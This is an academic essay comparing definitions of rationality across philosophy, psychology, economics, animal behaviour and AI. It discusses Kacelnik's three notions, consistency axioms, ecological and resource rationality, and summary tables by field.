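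Kacelnik's labels have also acquired several meanings. Zilhão and Veit both shorten PP-rationality to P-rationality, but Zilhão uses the term for having a network of beliefs and desires, while Veit uses it for psychologists' descriptions of how people form beliefs and make decisions. Hortal reports that David McFarland uses P-rationality for conscious deliberation and E-rationality for efficiency. A dog that catches a mouse with little effort could be E-rational in McFarland's sense after one chase, whereas Kacelnik would need to see several choices before calling it E-rational. Writers who use the labels therefore still have to say which standard they mean.

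### Dropping consistency

In another 2006 paper, Kacelnik, Schuck-Paim and Pompilio were optimistic about the differences between fields. Psychologists, economists and biologists had all found that real choosers break the axioms of consistent choice, and more and more of them accepted that this need not make the choosers inefficient in real life. Kacelnik and his colleagues still wanted to keep the axioms as standards for assessing behaviour.

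In reply, Berg and Gigerenzer deny that the fields are converging, because many behavioural economists believe that people's errors are common and harmful enough for governments to correct. They also reject the axioms as the standard of rationality. They argue that a research programme of measuring departures from the axioms strengthens the axioms' authority, whatever the researchers think of the people who depart from them.

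Their main objection is that the axioms are "content-blind", meaning that they apply to any set of choices regardless of the options or the chooser's needs. This makes them too strict in some cases, since an animal that occasionally tries a poorer feeding place to check whether it has improved may violate them and be better off for it. It also makes them too lax in others, since an addict whose choices are consistent satisfies them even while ruining his life.

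Content-blind standards also disagree with one another. In Wason's card problem, the same choices are errors by the rules of logic but sensible by the rules of probability. Overconfidence is another example. Suppose a woman's confidence in her answers is accurate on average but varies at random. The questions on which she feels surest will include many where chance has pushed her confidence up, so she will get fewer of them right than she expects. Psychologists interpreted this pattern as a bias, but later work showed that random variation alone could produce it. Berg and Gigerenzer, who discuss both examples, write that accepted norms later come to be seen as fallacies.

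They would judge behaviour by how well it suits its environment, which is the standard of ecological rationality. Their catalogue shopper compares only the first and last items, so she picks b from one catalogue and a from a rearranged copy. They see no reason to assume that she is at fault rather than the axiom. Eighteen years later, in *The rationality wars*, Gigerenzer (2024) still objected that heuristics-and-biases researchers had interpreted the theory of consistent choice as a universal norm for individuals.

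The same shopper can be used to defend the yardstick. An observer who doesn't know whether she prefers a or b can tell from her two choices that, unless she likes them equally, she once took the item she liked less while the other was available. A test of success could not show this, because the observer would first have to know what she wanted. The contradiction proves that she lost something by following her rule, but the rule may still be a good one if it saved her enough time to make up for the loss.

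Contradictions have also taught biologists things they might otherwise have missed. Schuck-Paim and colleagues looked into hunger because some animals' choices seemed to conflict. They would have had no puzzle if they had asked only whether the animals were well fed. Monteiro, Vasconcelos and Kacelnik, in *Starlings uphold principles of economic rationality for delay and probability of reward*, explain why contradictions are interesting in both economics and biology. Economists derive utility from consistent choice, while biologists assume consistent selective pressures when they model animals as fitness maximisers. In both cases, a contradiction suggests that the model has left something out.

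Some evidence also suggests that consistency goes with doing well. Bhui and colleagues cite studies that link numeracy and self-control to better decisions, as economists define them, and in turn to better social, financial and health outcomes. These are correlations, and people who are good with numbers might do well for other reasons. Still, while Pothos and Pleskac point out that nobody has shown incoherence to be harmful, it may be. Berg and Gigerenzer are right that consistency cannot define good behaviour, but their examples don't show that researchers should stop testing for it.

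### One standard for every case

Kacelnik imagined a creature that works out by reasoning which action will maximise its inclusive fitness, and always takes it. Such a creature would be rational in all three of his senses, at least if an observer described its options by their consequences. But the three standards agree here only because the creature wants to maximise its fitness. A couple who use contraception so that they can travel may reason well and choose consistently while leaving fewer descendants than they could.

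Cosmides and Tooby (2021), in *Adaptationism*, would let evolutionary biology decide which standards of rationality apply, by asking which ones suit an animal whose mind natural selection designed. Psychologists took their first standards from mathematicians, scientists, economists and philosophers. They compared people's reasoning with formal logic and Bayes' theorem, and compared how people test hypotheses with Karl Popper's advice to look for violations of the hypothesis.

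That is a good way to find out what a mind is for, but it does not replace the other standards. If the safest policy for a gazelle is to run from every rustle, selection might favour gazelles that always believe a predator is near. Most of those beliefs would be false, so they would be a poor guide for anyone who wanted to know what was in the bushes.

Veit has some hope that the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" could unify all three of Kacelnik's notions. An observer who takes this stance treats something as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, in order to predict and explain what it does. A biologist could treat a starling this way, and an economist could treat a firm this way. But this makes rationality an assumption that helps with prediction, whereas a philosopher who asks whether a juror believed the defendant guilty because of the evidence wants to know whether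 the assumption is true of her.

#### Counting the cost of thinking

Another approach combines process and outcome, rating a way of thinking by its results minus its costs. Bhui and colleagues treat "resource rationality" and "bounded optimality" as two names for this idea and define it as optimality subject to limits or costs on computational resources such as time and energy. This standard is more demanding than Simon's satisficing.

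Suppose the catalogue shopper has 100 items to choose from, listed in random order, and their values to her range evenly from 0 to 100. She decides in advance how many to read, and each one takes her the same effort. If she reads n items, the best of them will be worth 100 × n/(n + 1) to her on average.

| Items read | Average value of the best | Net value if reading costs 10 per item | Net value if reading costs 1 per item |
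| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50.0 | 40.0 | 49.0 |
| 2 | 66.7 | 46.7 | 64.7 |
| 3 | 75.0 | 45.0 | 72.0 |
| 9 | 90.0 | 0.0 | 81.0 |
| 100 | 99.0 | −901.0 | −1.0 |

If reading an item takes 10 points off her score, two is the best number to read, so her rule is right. If it takes off 1 point, she should read nine, and her rule loses her about 16 points. In neither case should she read the whole catalogue, so even the best rule will sometimes make her contradict herself when the order of the items changes. Berg and Gigerenzer call her rule sensible, but whether it is depends on how many points she loses by reading each item.

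The brain may face a similar trade-off. Glimcher (2022), a neuroscientist who studies economic choice, describes inconsistent choices as ones that nobody can interpret as serving a meaningful goal. *Efficiently irrational* (Bownds, 2022) summarises Glimcher's explanation of why people and animals make them. A brain that represents the values of options more precisely may choose more consistently, but it also uses more energy, so some inconsistency may be the best compromise.

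Suppose extra precision raises a monkey's chance of picking the better of two foods from 70% to 95%. If the foods are worth 10 and 9, the monkey gains 0.25 on average, which may not be worth the extra effort. If they are worth 10 and 2, it gains 2. Animals should therefore choose less carefully when little is at stake. This would fit Yamada's finding that marmosets' choices formed more circles when the animals were full than when they were hungry.

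A well-known difficulty with the theory is that working out how many items to read also takes effort. To arrive at nine, the shopper has to know how the values vary and do some algebra, and she would have to decide whether that effort was worthwhile. Bhui and colleagues conclude that a fixed part of the decision system must stop this regress, and suggest that slower processes such as learning and evolution may have shaped it. The shopper may have found from earlier catalogues that a few items are enough.

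Her habit would then suit the catalogues she learned from, but perhaps not others. Bhui and colleagues cite the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learning method is best in every possible environment. Any standard based on results must therefore specify which environments count and how to value the results. A biologist would measure the shopper's gains by her fitness and an economist by her own preferences, while a reliabilist would ask how often her methods led to true beliefs. Resource rationality gives them a common formula, but each has to supply the measure of value.

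The formula also ignores whether people have any reason to trust the rules they follow, which matters to many philosophers. Someone could follow an efficient rule without any such reason, just as the sports fan reached the right conclusion by a rule that would allow any conclusion. Like rational analysis, the formula can fit almost any behaviour if researchers choose the costs after seeing the behaviour. Glimcher's version is less open to this objection, because physiologists can measure how much energy a brain uses.

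### Letting each field set its own standard

Hortal thinks the search for a single definition is a mistake, because each discipline's standard follows from its aims and methods. He borrows the Spanish philosopher Gustavo Bueno's distinction between concepts, which are precise tools that belong to one discipline, and ideas, which cross disciplines and let people compare the concepts. "Freedom" means civil liberties to a political scientist, a feeling of agency to a psychologist and the unconstrained motion of particles to a physicist, and these meanings don't contradict each other. In Hortal's analogy, a student asked to analyse a sentence on the blackboard says it consists of calcium carbonate, which is true of the chalk but doesn't help with the grammar.

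He therefore rejects the attempt by Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman to fit economics and psychology under one heading, "inclusive rationality". Fumagalli, in *Standard rationality versus inclusive rationality*, quotes their statement that inclusive rationality "does not dictate the normative structure of preferences". This points to a problem for any umbrella definition, since accepting more kinds of behaviour as rational leaves fewer grounds for criticising behaviour.

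Hortal's argument works well when fields ask different questions. A biologist who explains why starlings like company can agree with a philosopher who denies that starlings reason. The argument works less well when two fields advise the same person, as in his example of retirement saving. Researchers in the Kahneman tradition attribute people's failure to join a pension scheme to procrastination, and would enrol them automatically. Gigerenzer's followers would teach them a simple rule, such as saving 15% of their pay. Hortal recommends using both methods, which is reasonable if both sides agree that the person ought to save more. If they disagree about whether she is making a mistake, the employer still has to decide whether to enrol her.

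The dispute between Kahneman and Gigerenzer also shows that researchers in the same discipline can have different aims. Both studied judgement and decision-making, and Hortal attributes their disagreement to the different traditions they drew on, cognitive psychology for Kahneman and evolutionary psychology for Gigerenzer.

### Whether the definitions belong to fields

Kacelnik named his three notions after disciplines, but the disciplines are more mixed than the names suggest. Bateson notes that researchers on animal behaviour have used "rationality" for both the mechanisms of choice and the outcome. Blaisdell uses both senses in one encyclopaedia entry, which defines being rational as reasoning by logic and then adds that rational behaviour can be optimal behaviour. Economics includes Simon's procedural rationality, which concerns how choices are made, and philosophy includes reliabilism,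 which judges beliefs by whether the process that produced them tends to produce true ones.

*(Ir)rationality in AI*, a survey by Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), describes the same division in artificial intelligence. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote a standard AI textbook, distinguish systems that think rationally, by following laws of logic, from systems that act rationally, by doing what they can expect to turn out best. Researchers test action more often because it is easier to observe. Russell also distinguishes several goals for designers. A perfectly rational system always takes the action with the highest expected utility. A system with only calculative rationality would eventually find that action, but perhaps too late, like a chess program that finds the winning move after its time runs out. A bounded-optimal system does at least as well as any other with the same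 computing resources.

The table sorts examples from all these fields by the standard they apply.

| Field | Good reasoning | Consistency | Success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Philosophy | Lord: responding correctly to the reasons one has | Broome: having a coherent mind | Papineau: using methods that yield true beliefs |
| Psychology | Stanovich: noticing and overriding a tempting answer | Tversky and Kahneman: choosing the same programme however someone describes it | Gigerenzer: using rules that work in their environment |
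| Economics | Simon: deliberating appropriately | Afriat: making purchases that fit a utility function | Simon: finding the cheapest adequate diet |
| Animal behaviour | Schleihauf and colleagues: revising a belief when the evidence changes | Bateson and colleagues: keeping the same preferences when a decoy appears | Kacelnik: maximising inclusive fitness |
| Artificial intelligence | Following the laws of logic | Having consistent preferences | Acting for the best expected result |

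Every field has an example of every standard. Bateson's division of rationality into process and outcome therefore works better than a division by discipline, because one field can contain both. But it groups consistency and success under "outcome", although the addict is consistent without doing well and the bird with circular preferences does well without seeming consistent. It also has no obvious place for reliabilism or resource rationality, which judge a process by its outcomes.

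Kacelnik was right to count three standards of rationality, but he tied them too closely to academic disciplines. Broome, a philosopher who judges minds by their coherence, has more in common with an economist checking whether a shopper's purchases are consistent than with Lord, another philosopher. Among psychologists, Gigerenzer is closer to a biologist than to Kahneman.
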